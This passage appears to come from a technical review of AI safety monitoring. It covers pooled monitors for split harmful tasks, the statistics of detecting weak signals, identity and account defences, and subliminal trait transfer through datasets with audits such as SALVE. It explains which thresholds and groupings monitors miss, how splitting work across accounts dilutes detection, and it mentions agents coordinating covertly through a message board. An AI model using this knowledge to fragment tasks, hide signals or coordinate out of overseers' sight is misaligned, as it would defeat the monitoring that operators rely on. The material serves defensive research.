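| What the monitor reads and judges | AUROC | Recall | First alarm in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
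| Current message only | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| Conversation so far, for the combined intent of the tasks | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| Conversation so far, for the agent's current action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Relevant extracts from the conversation so far | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

Monitors' recall rose by 15 to 18 percentage points when they read the earlier conversation. Nearly all the mistimed alarms came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm. Many companies would welcome such a warning, and allowing a grace period of four messages raised the monitors' timing scores by 14 to 27 points. Early alarms also have a drawback, because the monitor may be reacting to how a request sounds. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions still raised an alarm in 28% to 48% of matched transcripts where the agent refused at the first harmful step.

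The benchmark puts all the parts of each task in one transcript, so it doesn't test pooling across sessions. Testing that would also require redefining the benchmark's window, because an agent that sees only harmless parts may never commit to anything harmful. Azarafrooz set out to measure detection before the final act, but the judge gave one verdict on each whole case, so the results don't show when it would have raised an alarm.

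Brown and colleagues count the harmful steps before the first refusal, and for a missed attack they count its full length. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the count was 37.2 steps with the per-transcript monitor and 25.4 with the pooled one. Some of that difference comes from attacks that only the pooled monitor caught, rather than from catching the same attacks earlier.

A pooled monitor also takes time to gather evidence. If the judge reads a cluster only after it holds four suspicious requests, an attacker who splits a task into six parts may already have most of what they need. Lowering the threshold to two would give an earlier warning but also send many more harmless clusters to the judge.

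## Choosing which outputs to judge together

A pooled monitor can add up weak evidence only if the outputs containing it are in the same pool. Isak and Dressman's monitor had data on which sessions belonged to each user, while Brown and colleagues' monitor had to infer this. That difference may partly explain why Isak and Dressman's monitor gained more from pooling.

### What a bad group costs

Suppose a monitor gives every output a suspicion score. Scores for harmless outputs are independent and follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One actor has produced 20 outputs whose scores are half a standard deviation higher on average.

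If the monitor adds up those 20 scores, the shifts total 20 × 0.5 = 10. Random variation grows more slowly because high and low scores partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the sum is √20, or 4.47. The total is therefore 10/4.47 = 2.2 standard deviations above the average total for 20 harmless outputs.

Now suppose the same 20 outputs are mixed into a pool of 2,000. The shifts still total 10, because the other 1,980 scores average zero. But those scores add noise, and the standard deviation of the sum rises to √2000, or 44.7. The combined score falls to 0.22. In general, if $k$ of the $n$ outputs in a pool have a shift of $\mu$, the combined score is

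$$\frac{k\mu}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The table shows how several groupings of the same outputs compare.

| Outputs in the pool | Combined score | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 from the actor | 2.2 | 46% |
| All 20, plus 20 harmless ones | 1.6 | 23% |
| Only 10 of the 20 | 1.6 | 23% |
| Only 4 of the 20 | 1.0 | 9% |
| All 20, plus 1,980 harmless ones | 0.22 | 2% |

Leaving out half of the actor's outputs lowers the monitor's recall as much as doubling the pool by adding harmless outputs. In the largest pool, recall is below the 3% the monitor would get from reading just one of the actor's outputs.

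Large pools work well when many outputs contain the signal. If 200 of the 2,000 outputs had the same shift, the combined score would be 2.2 again. As a rough rule, averaging all the outputs works when the number with a signal is well above $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 45 here.

### Trying every possible group

A monitor that doesn't know which 20 outputs belong together could try every set of 20. There are about 4 × 10⁴⁷ of them, and with so many sets, some will have very high combined scores by luck. Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2010), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, use a standard bound on this luck. If none of $N$ groups contains a signal, the highest combined score among them is on average at most

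$$\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

The natural logarithm of 4 × 10⁴⁷ is about 110, so the bound is about 14.8. To avoid false alarms, the monitor would need a threshold of roughly 15 standard deviations, but the actor's real group scores only 2.2.

A threshold of 15 is somewhat too cautious, because the sets overlap and their scores rise and fall together. The best set is the 20 highest-scoring outputs, which can be found by sorting. In harmless traffic, those 20 have a combined score of about 12 on average, and a threshold of about 13 keeps the false-positive rate near 1%. But each output in the actor's group would need to shift by almost 3 standard deviations for the group to score 13. A per-transcript monitor with a 1% false-positive rate would already catch about 70% of such outputs.

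Detection is far easier when the monitor already knows which outputs belong together. If the 2,000 outputs come from 100 accounts with 20 outputs each, the bound drops from 14.8 to 3.0. A threshold of 3.7 keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 100 accounts at 1%. The actor's 20 outputs would still usually score below that threshold, but about 55 outputs with the same shift would reach it on average.

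Waiting for more outputs helps a monitor that knows which outputs belong together. *On Statistical-Computational Gaps in Graph Combinatorial Testing Problems* (Choi, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) lists the shifts required for detection for many kinds of group. For known, separate groups of $K$ outputs, the shift needed in each output shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$. If a small group could be any set of outputs, the required shift stays about the same as $K$ grows, at least until $K$ approaches $\sqrt{n}$.

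When a monitor scores the messages between every pair of agents, sorting no longer finds the best group, because the highest-scoring pairs usually involve unrelated agents. Suppose 20 of 2,000 agents coordinate secretly. They form 190 pairs, so a shift of about 1.1 standard deviations in each pair's score would lift the group's combined score to 15. However, checking every group of 20 would take far longer than the age of the universe, and a quick check for single extreme pairs would need a shift of about 5 standard deviations. Choi and colleagues give evidence that no fast method does much better in large networks, although this depends on an unproved conjecture.

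### Testing for a signal without finding it

An investigator who can't tell which outputs belong together can still test whether a pool of outputs contains any signal. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) develops a method for this from a story by the statistician John Tukey. In the story, a psychologist runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, which is fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance alone.

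Tukey's test, which he called higher criticism, measures how far the number of significant results exceeds what chance would produce. Donoho and Jin make the comparison at every significance level $\alpha$ up to a limit $\alpha_0$ and take the largest result:

$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big(F(\alpha)-\alpha\big)}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

Here $F(\alpha)$ is the share of the $n$ outputs that are significant at level $\alpha$. The psychologist's result at the 5% level is −0.43, slightly worse than chance.

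Higher criticism can detect signals that are too rare to affect the average and too weak to stand out individually. *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2015) reports simulations with pools of a million scores, in which about 1 in 1,000 was shifted by 2 standard deviations. The sum of all the scores would be only 2 standard deviations above its expected value without a signal. But about 233 harmless scores should exceed 3.5 by chance, along with about 67 of the shifted ones, and those extra 67 are 4.4 times the standard deviation of the count expected by chance. Over 100 simulations of each kind, the higher criticism values for pools with and without a signal were well separated.

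There is a limit to how rare and weak the signals can be. If $k$ of $n$ outputs carry a signal, let $\beta = \ln(n/k)/\ln n$. For $\beta$ between 1/2 and 3/4, the shift must be greater than

$$\sqrt{(2\beta-1)\ln n}.$$

Higher criticism works down to this boundary in very large pools, even if nobody knows how rare or strong the signals are. Below it, according to Donoho and Jin, "all methods fail". If 20 of 2,000 outputs carry a signal, the boundary is a shift of about 1.27 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.5 standard deviations is undetectable without further information about the group.

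The formula is also optimistic for a pool this small. With a shift of 2, about 3 of the 20 outputs would score above 3, along with about 3 harmless ones. If every output were harmless, six or more would still score above 3 about 6% of the time, so a total of six isn't strong evidence.

Higher criticism also doesn't identify which outputs carry the signal. A company could use it to choose which day's traffic or which product to examine more closely, but not to ban an account.

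Correlated scores cause more trouble. The 2015 review warns that the ordinary version of the test can perform badly when correlations are strong. For example, two thousand reports from one template could all score slightly high for the same innocent reason. An adapted version of the test can make use of a known pattern of correlation, but a monitor would first have to estimate that pattern accurately.

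The result also depends on what the investigator treats as normal. In gene data from leukaemia patients, Donoho and Jin found a result that had a probability of about 1 in 20,000 if harmless scores followed a bell curve, but about 1 in 100 when they compared it with shuffled data.

Researchers who use the test to look for disease outbreaks compare each area's case count with its own history. If 2 of the previous 99 days had more cases than today, today's p-value is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 3%. A monitor could likewise compare an account's suspicion scores with its past scores, but a new account has no history, and an older account may have been misbehaving all along.

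### Grouping by account, content, time or resource

The simplest way to group outputs is by account, which assumes that actors and accounts match one to one. An actor who splits the 20 outputs evenly across five accounts would have only 4 in each, with a combined score of 1.0 per account. When a whole company shares an account, by contrast, thousands of employees' ordinary requests dilute one person's harmful ones.

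Grouping outputs by content, as Brown and colleagues' live clustering does, assumes that related outputs resemble each other. This grouping can fail when two steps of the same job concern different subjects, because each step may look more like honest requests about its own subject than like the other step.

A monitor can also look for suspicious periods. If the 20 outputs were consecutive, the monitor would have to check only 1,981 stretches of 20 outputs rather than 4 × 10⁴⁷ sets, and the bound on the highest score by chance would be 3.9. The length of the suspicious period is usually unknown too, so the monitor has to test stretches of different lengths. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) explains that this adds little difficulty if the threshold depends on the length of each stretch.

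On a busy service, though, one actor's outputs are rarely consecutive. If 2,000 requests arrive in the hour when the actor sends 20, pooling the whole hour gives the diluted score of 0.22. Grouping outputs by time is more useful within a narrower record, such as one account's history or the edits to a low-traffic website like the German wiki that OpenAI's agents used.

Outputs may also share a resource, such as a file, a server or a stolen password. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found far more of the relevant activity by searching transcripts for mentions of the agents' message board than by searching for signs of the intrusion. A shared resource is good evidence of a connection because information can pass through it. But investigators have to know which resource to look for, and it must be unusual enough to distinguish the agents involved from the rest. All the agents on that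 test could install software from the same store, so grouping them by use of the store would have included agents that never saw the board.

### Finding the user who differs from everyone else

Another approach groups outputs by user and looks for the user whose outputs differ most from everyone else's. Researchers call this steganographer identification when the goal is to find someone hiding messages. It doesn't require examples of the hiding method, because most users are innocent and their outputs show what is normal.

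Pevny (2014), in *Universal Batch Steganalysis*, reports large tests of this idea that he carried out with Ker. They collected pictures from a social network and used 200 from each of 4,000 users, or 800,000 in total. In each trial they chose a set of users at random, with 100 pictures each, and hid a message in one user's pictures. Their detector then worked in three steps:

1. It described each picture with 274 numbers that respond to hidden data but not much to the picture's subject.
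2. It measured how much each pair of users' collections differed.
3. It compared each user's distance from their nearest neighbours with those neighbours' distances from their own neighbours.

For example, if a user is typically 3 units from their neighbours, while those neighbours are 1 unit from their own neighbours, the user's outlier score is about 3, whereas an ordinary score is near 1.

Pevny and Ker repeated each test 500 times and reported the guilty user's average rank. Among 100 users, guessing would give an average rank of 50.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. When the hidden message exceeded about 0.15 bits per image coefficient, the detector identified the guilty user, even among 1,600 users.

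More detailed descriptions of the pictures did not always improve the results. In one set of tests with shorter messages, using 7,850 numbers per picture gave poor average ranks of 23 to 40 out of 100, because small random differences accumulated. Pevny and Ker then used examples of hidden messages to find the combinations of numbers that changed most when a message was hidden. This lowered the average rank to between 1.1 and 2.1 when the examples came from the same hiding program as the test, and to between 1.1 and 15.5 when they came from a different one.

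These ranks don't show how often the detector would accuse an innocent person. The tests always had exactly one guilty user, and somebody ranks first even when everyone is innocent. An investigator would still need a threshold for when the top user is suspicious enough. The detector was also given the user who posted each picture, so it can't handle one person with several accounts.

Innocent users also differ, and Pevny calls this the main cause of false accusations. In a related test on nine photographers, detectors trained on pictures by eight of them were tested on single pictures by the one left out. The error rate ranged from 0.6% for one photographer to 13.7% for another. Adjusting for each photographer's usual style reduced the highest rate to 7.8%, but required some pictures known to be clean.

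On pictures from unfamiliar photographers, a detector with a "don't know" option had a false-positive rate of 2.8%, compared with 16.5% for an ordinary detector. It gave no verdict on about 54% of the pictures. This trade-off may suit a pooled monitor, because it has many other outputs to judge and a few confident errors can make the combined score wrong.

The same method would probably work less well on customers of AI models. A translator and a chemist may get very different outputs for innocent reasons, so the monitor would need to compare customers who do similar work. And if most copies of a model share a hidden behavior, those copies won't be outliers.

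### Two worlds with the same traffic

All these methods need some trace of the connection between outputs, and there may be none. For example, three new accounts might each send one request to an AI company. Each answer is harmless alone, but all three together would allow someone to do something dangerous. The accounts could belong to one person who combines the answers on a laptop at home, or to three strangers who never meet. If the requests, their timing and the account details are identical in both cases, these methods can't tell them apart.

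A monitor that sees only this traffic must act alike in both worlds. It can flip a coin, but the odds have to be the same. If it blocks the third request with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{block} \mid \text{one actor}) = P(\text{block} \mid \text{three strangers}) = q.$$

Its recall on this traffic therefore equals its false-positive rate. The argument is the same as for a monitor reading one secret share, even though this monitor reads all the requests. A more capable monitor might work out that the three answers are dangerous together, but it still couldn't tell whether anyone has combined them. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument for language-model services.

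The argument is strongest when many innocent people send the same requests. If 9 in 10 such sets of requests come from a single attacker, blocking them all may be sensible. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the company would block 999 innocent sets for every attack it stopped. For ordinary programming or chemistry questions, the true rate is surely closer to 1 in 1,000.

Real traffic is also rarely identical in the two worlds, because one person's requests may share phrases or follow a logical order that strangers' requests wouldn't. Brown and colleagues' monitor caught some attacks across accounts because of such traces. So pooling can still be useful, but better analysis of the traffic can't always replace information about who is behind it.

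### Identity, account costs and records

Verified identity could supply some of that information. If the company knows that all three accounts belong to one person, it can judge their requests together. Without verification, it may be very hard to stop one person from posing as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) shows that false identities are always possible in computer networks without a central authority, except under unrealistic assumptions about the participants' resources and coordination.

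An AI company is in a better position than such a network because it controls its own accounts and can act as the authority or rely on another one. The difficult part is that the authority has to ensure each person gets only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate false identities completely, and notes that it depends on the authority doing this. Someone could still get a second identity by using another company's model, unless the two companies compared customer records.

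Even perfect verification would identify each user but would not show who combines the answers. Three colleagues with genuine accounts could share their answers over lunch, and the monitor could not distinguish them from three people who had never met.

Identity verification greatly reduces privacy. The company would hold a person's questions about illness, debt or politics under their legal name, and a leak or a government demand could expose them all. A separate certifier could confirm that each person has only one account without passing on the name, but a long enough history may still reveal who the person is. Verification also shuts out people who lack documents or have good reason to fear identifying themselves. These harms are easier to justify when verification is required for a few dangerous capabilities than for general use of a chatbot.

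Charging for new accounts, or making people wait for them, is less intrusive. It works best against schemes that need thousands of accounts. At $10 each, 5,000 accounts would cost $50,000, but a job split into six parts would need only six accounts, or $60. A state-backed spying group could easily pay that, but a student in a poor country might not be able to. Douceur's point about resources applies here, because a price limits each person to roughly one account only if attackers have about as much to spend as everyone else.

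Records of where outputs go would address the linkage argument most directly, because they would show whether anyone had combined the answers. Keeping these records is practical inside a company's own systems, because a monitor can use a log of what each session reads and writes to decide which sessions to pool. Such logging has little effect on privacy when the logged files contain no personal data.

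The company's records end once a human user has the answers. To track the answers further, the company would have to watch what people copy, save and send on their own computers, which would be far more intrusive than checking their identity. Even then it would miss answers written on paper. Records therefore work well for agents that coordinate inside one company's systems, but poorly for a person who splits a task and assembles the results at home.

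## Traits carried by a dataset as a whole

When one model is trained on another's outputs, an auditor doesn't have to work out which outputs belong together, because they already form a dataset. But the auditor can read the whole dataset and still not know what a model will learn from it. For example, Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model picked up a preference for owls from lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

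### Learning to love cats from numbers

The experiment has four steps:

1. A teacher model receives a system prompt, an instruction that comes before every conversation, telling it to love a certain animal.
2. The teacher continues thousands of lists of random numbers.
3. A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers.
4. A student, which is a fresh copy of the same model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the system prompt.

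The experimenters then ask the student about its favourite animal. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) ran a version with 100,000 lists per teacher in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*. The original model named a cat in 8% of its answers, and students of a cat-loving teacher did so in 42%.

Students of a teacher instructed to hate cats also named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, so a student may pick up a topic without the teacher's attitude to it. The teacher's attitude made a big difference for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time when the teacher loved it and 3% of the time when the teacher hated it.

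The traits can be harmful. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can learn violent tendencies from data with no references to violence.

The effect is also fragile. Most experiments on open models use LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without one, compared with 9% for the untrained model. An auditor who tests a finished student under the wrong system prompt could therefore miss the trait.

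That paper's title is probably too strong. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works. Hu, Koyejo and Potts also produced it by training only the vectors that represent a model's vocabulary (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026).

### Must the student start as a copy of the teacher?

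In the original work by Cloud and colleagues, a student did not learn the trait when its base model differed from the teacher's. Madl (2026) summarises their theoretical reason for expecting this in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*. If teacher and student start from the same weights, a training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. This is not guaranteed if they start from different weights.

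Later experiments have loosened this condition. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing positive feelings about New York City, Catholicism or Stalin between model families through normal-looking text instead of numbers. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) selected examples from an ordinary dataset of better and worse answers, and these examples changed the behaviour of models from several families. Madl found that a preference for a single word passed about as strongly to a student with a different base model as to one with the same base model, when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for nearly every word rather than from finished text.

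A shared starting model therefore seems to matter most for data like number lists. An auditor can't assume that a dataset of ordinary text is safe just because a different model wrote it.

### How small pushes add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect with a property they call log-linearity. They represent a system prompt $s$ by a vector $\phi(s)$, and a training example, made up of a question $p$ and a response $r$, by another vector $\psi(p,r)$. With $\phi(\varnothing)$ for an empty system prompt, the approximation is

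$$\log \Pr(r \mid p, s) - \log \Pr(r \mid p) \;\approx\; \langle \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing),\; \psi(p,r) \rangle.$$

The left side measures how much more likely the prompt makes the response. The right side is positive when the example points in the same direction as the trait. A teacher with the owl prompt tends to write responses that the prompt makes more likely, so its number lists point slightly towards owls on average. Training moves the student roughly in the direction of the sum of all the examples, and the student then behaves somewhat as if it had the owl prompt.

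Suppose each list pushes the student towards owls by 0.005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The push from one list is almost entirely noise. Over 10,000 independent lists, the pushes total 50 on average, while the standard deviation of the total is 10. The average push is also the divergence per list, and divergence adds up over outputs in the same way.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured how the trait prompt shifts the teacher's activations on average. This shift is a steering vector, because adding it to a model's activations makes the model act as if it had the trait. Students that trained on the teacher's numbers developed a similar shift. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect vanished. Undoing the shift in a trained student removed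 more than half of the trait.

They also found one reason small pushes survive training. A few of the student's trainable weights get far larger updates than the rest, and under the simplest training method these updates drown out the push towards the trait. Common methods such as Adam adjust the step size for each weight, so a small but consistent push can build up.

The two accounts agree that many weak effects add up, but they disagree about whether those effects should transfer to other models. Blank and colleagues argue that some effects of a steering vector follow from its meaning, while others are quirks of one model. Filtering removes the meaningful effects from the number lists and leaves the quirks, which other models don't share. Aden-Ali and colleagues instead assume that different models represent examples in roughly the same way, so the effects should sometimes transfer. Both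 may be right about their own data, because number lists may carry mostly quirks, while varied text offers many weak associations that models have in common.

Researchers also disagree about whether students always learn a steering vector. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) found that students learned one when the teacher's trait came from an added steering vector, but not when it came from a system prompt. A steering vector trained directly on data from prompted teachers also failed to pass on the trait. Hadley and Gultepe used mostly different models from Blank and colleagues and built their vectors differently, so the conflict is unresolved.

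Their other main result supports the idea of quirks. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. This made the effect 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times in Llama, even though noise should have weakened any meaningful link between owls and particular numbers.

### Why it takes so many examples

Experiments usually need tens of thousands of examples, possibly because a small dataset doesn't contain enough information about the trait. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, tested this explanation with teachers whose trait was a known steering vector. Some students learned from the numbers the teacher had written, and others from the teacher's full probabilities at each step.

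A few hundred examples with full probabilities were enough to recover the vector almost exactly, but students given only the written numbers fell well short even after tens of thousands. This is because each written number is a random draw that reveals little about the probabilities behind it, though more examples average out this noise.

An auditor with access to the teacher could likewise learn far more from each example than an auditor with only the text. But this test used a simple kind of trait, and training changed only one vector in each student model.

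### No sender and no message

Unlike steganography, subliminal learning doesn't require anyone to hide anything. Syla and Li (2026), in notes on a lecture by one of Aden-Ali's co-authors, stress that the models are not encrypting or decrypting a message. In some experiments, the system prompt instructs the teacher to imbue its answers with its love for the animal, but teachers that got their trait from earlier training or a steering vector also pass it on without such an instruction.

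The numbers don't have to come from a teacher. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which uniformly random numbers to train it on. This preliminary result shows that the numbers themselves need not contain a message. It doesn't show that such preferences arise by accident, because Long and Paulo chose the numbers with the animal in mind.

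An auditor would usually look for a plan in the teacher's reasoning or for text to decode, but here there may be neither. A statistical test may show that the numbers differ from what the model normally writes, but many harmless instructions would also change them, so the auditor needs to know what the difference will do to a student.

### What reading, activations and gradients reveal

The simplest audit is to show the data to a capable model and ask what the examples have in common. Hadley and Gultepe cite the original study's finding that models with hundreds or thousands of examples in their context could not identify the trait. Hidden traits may be a little easier to identify in normal-looking text. In the comments on *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, one of the post's writers reports asking Claude whether each of three datasets contained a hidden bias and what it was, and says Claude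 got one of the three right.

Hadley and Gultepe then looked for the trait in a model's internal activations. They averaged the activations over 512 examples from a teacher with an animal trait and, separately, over 512 ordinary examples. The difference between the two averages had no detectable connection with the animal.

Gradients did somewhat better. A gradient shows how a model's activations would have to change to make the data more predictable. When the teacher's trait came from a steering vector, the average gradient pointed partly towards that vector. The effect was clear in Gemma and weaker in Llama. But Hadley and Gultepe could recognise it only because they already had the vectors for the animals they were testing. When the trait came from a system prompt, the gradients revealed nothing useful.

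These results show that an auditor who doesn't know what to look for needs a way to search. They come from two fairly small models and simple averages, so they don't prove that activations can never reveal such a trait.

### Searching for a sentence that explains the data

Hu and colleagues published such a method, called SALVE, in September 2026. It looks for the system prompt that best predicts the dataset. If $s^*$ is the teacher's real prompt and $s$ is a guess, the average error in predicting the data is

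$$\text{error}(s) = \text{constant} + \mathbb{E}_x\, D\big(P(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, s)\big),$$

where $x$ is a question and $D$ is the divergence between the two distributions of answers. The divergence is zero when the guess is right. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, every other prompt has a larger error. With unlimited data and a perfect search, an auditor would therefore recover the exact prompt.

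A perfect search is impossible in practice because there are far too many possible prompts, so SALVE approximates it in three steps:

1. It replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the model predicts the dataset well. The result works like a prompt but isn't readable.
2. It asks the same model to state its system prompt in words.
3. It builds the answer sentence by sentence. In each round the model proposes 64 continuations, and SALVE keeps the four that best predict a sample of 256 examples.

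Hu and colleagues tested SALVE on number lists from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, with five runs for each animal. They compared it with LARGO, an earlier method that uses SALVE's first two steps, and with seven other ways of searching for a prompt. They also gave each recovered prompt to a model and asked the model to name its favourite animal.

| Prompt | Runs that named the animal | Answers naming the animal under this prompt |
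|---|---|---|
| Teacher's real prompt | – | 98% |
| SALVE | 18 of 20 | 88% |
| LARGO | 7 of 20 | 38% |
| Seven other methods | 0 of 20 each | 6–9% |
| Model's default prompt | – | 5% |

The gap between SALVE and the other methods is too large to be luck, although 20 runs on four animals give only a rough estimate of SALVE's success rate. SALVE also identified the trait in datasets that barely changed the student. Two Llama models, for instance, hardly learned from the numbers under the usual training method but did after Hu and colleagues changed it. Flagging data that seem harmless to one student may therefore be correct.

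Real datasets mix material from many sources. Hu and colleagues replaced part of each dataset with random numbers or with number lists from an ordinary model. As the share of lists from the animal-loving teacher grew, SALVE began to name the animal at about the point where the student began to prefer it. This is encouraging because SALVE worked whenever the data still affected the student. But the added material was also numbers, and each dataset had only 10,000 examples.

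SALVE was much less reliable when the teacher's trait came from a steering vector. In roughly a third of those runs, the search found a prompt that named the animal but selected another that predicted the data better. Some traits may have no short description in words that fits the data well.

In a harder test, Hu and colleagues used Aden-Ali and colleagues' method to select 25,000 pairs of answers that encourage flattery or malice. They ran SALVE three times with each of five models. One AI model then read each recovered prompt and predicted how the data would change a model's behaviour, and another checked the predictions. For almost every model, at least one run produced a prompt that clearly indicated the trait. On random pairs from the same source, SALVE nearly always returned generic prompts. But a real auditor wouldn't know which of the three runs to believe.

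An audit may detect a real effect but identify the wrong trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training changed students' preferences for 30 related traits, such as colours. In 678 of 900 cases, the preference for some other trait increased more than the preference for the teacher's own trait. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. This is a bigger problem for audits of trained students than for SALVE, which tries to recover the teacher's prompt.

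### Where the signal sits

Madl argues that the right audit depends on which part of the model the trait passes through. In one test with a small digit-recognition network, Madl checked before training a student whether its first update would point in the direction the teacher had moved. This check predicted which students would pick up the teacher's ability, with an AUROC of 0.997.

The same check was unreliable for language models with a preference for a single word. Its AUROC was 0.94 in one model and 0.49, no better than guessing, in another. The preference passed through the model's output vocabulary, where similar words are linked, so removing the word from the training data did not stop it. In tests with several names, such as company names, the student's probability of using the removed name rose to an average of 0.40, an average increase of about 2,500-fold.

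This kind of trait is easy to find after training because the student uses the word unusually often. A scan that compared students with clean copies reached an AUROC of at least 0.996 without being given the word.

Conditional behaviours were harder to audit. Madl trained students on data from a teacher that agreed with users' false claims. The data excluded words such as "yes" and "wrong", but the students still picked up 63% of the effect, mostly through the model's inner layers. The check before training gave only a weak signal. The scan after training detected something odd but didn't identify what it was, and two other kinds of test also failed.

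These students learned from conversations that still contained users' claims, which is less surprising than learning from unrelated numbers. Madl's tests also came before SALVE, which found signs of flattery in preference data with some models. A method that searches for a description of behaviour may do better here than one that searches for unusual words, but the two experiments used different kinds of data.

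Another option is to read the trait from the trained student's weights. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in the weights into words and could identify the trait of nearly every student. This method doesn't require the training data, but it requires the original model for comparison and can only be used after the student has been trained.

### What a dataset audit needs

An auditor needs the dataset, and preferably everything else the student will train on. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of harmful data. An auditor who examines only part of a training set may therefore misjudge the whole.

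The auditor also needs the right model. SALVE uses gradients to adjust a model's inputs, which an ordinary customer of a commercial model can't do. In the tests on numbers, the model that wrote the data also ran the search. A company that buys data or collects them from the internet may not know which model wrote them. It could repeat the search with several candidates, or use the model it plans to train, since that model's behaviour is what matters.

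Finally, the audit takes about as much computation as training the student. The search runs twelve rounds of 64 candidates, each scored on 256 examples, so the model processes about 197,000 examples, or roughly 20 passes through a dataset of 10,000. Tuning the adjustable vectors adds to this. The students in these tests trained for only ten passes, but training on an example takes more computation than scoring it. This much computation is practical for a small model. In a much larger dataset with a few thousand harmful examples, a sample of 256 might contain none of them, and the auditor would have to score far more examples.
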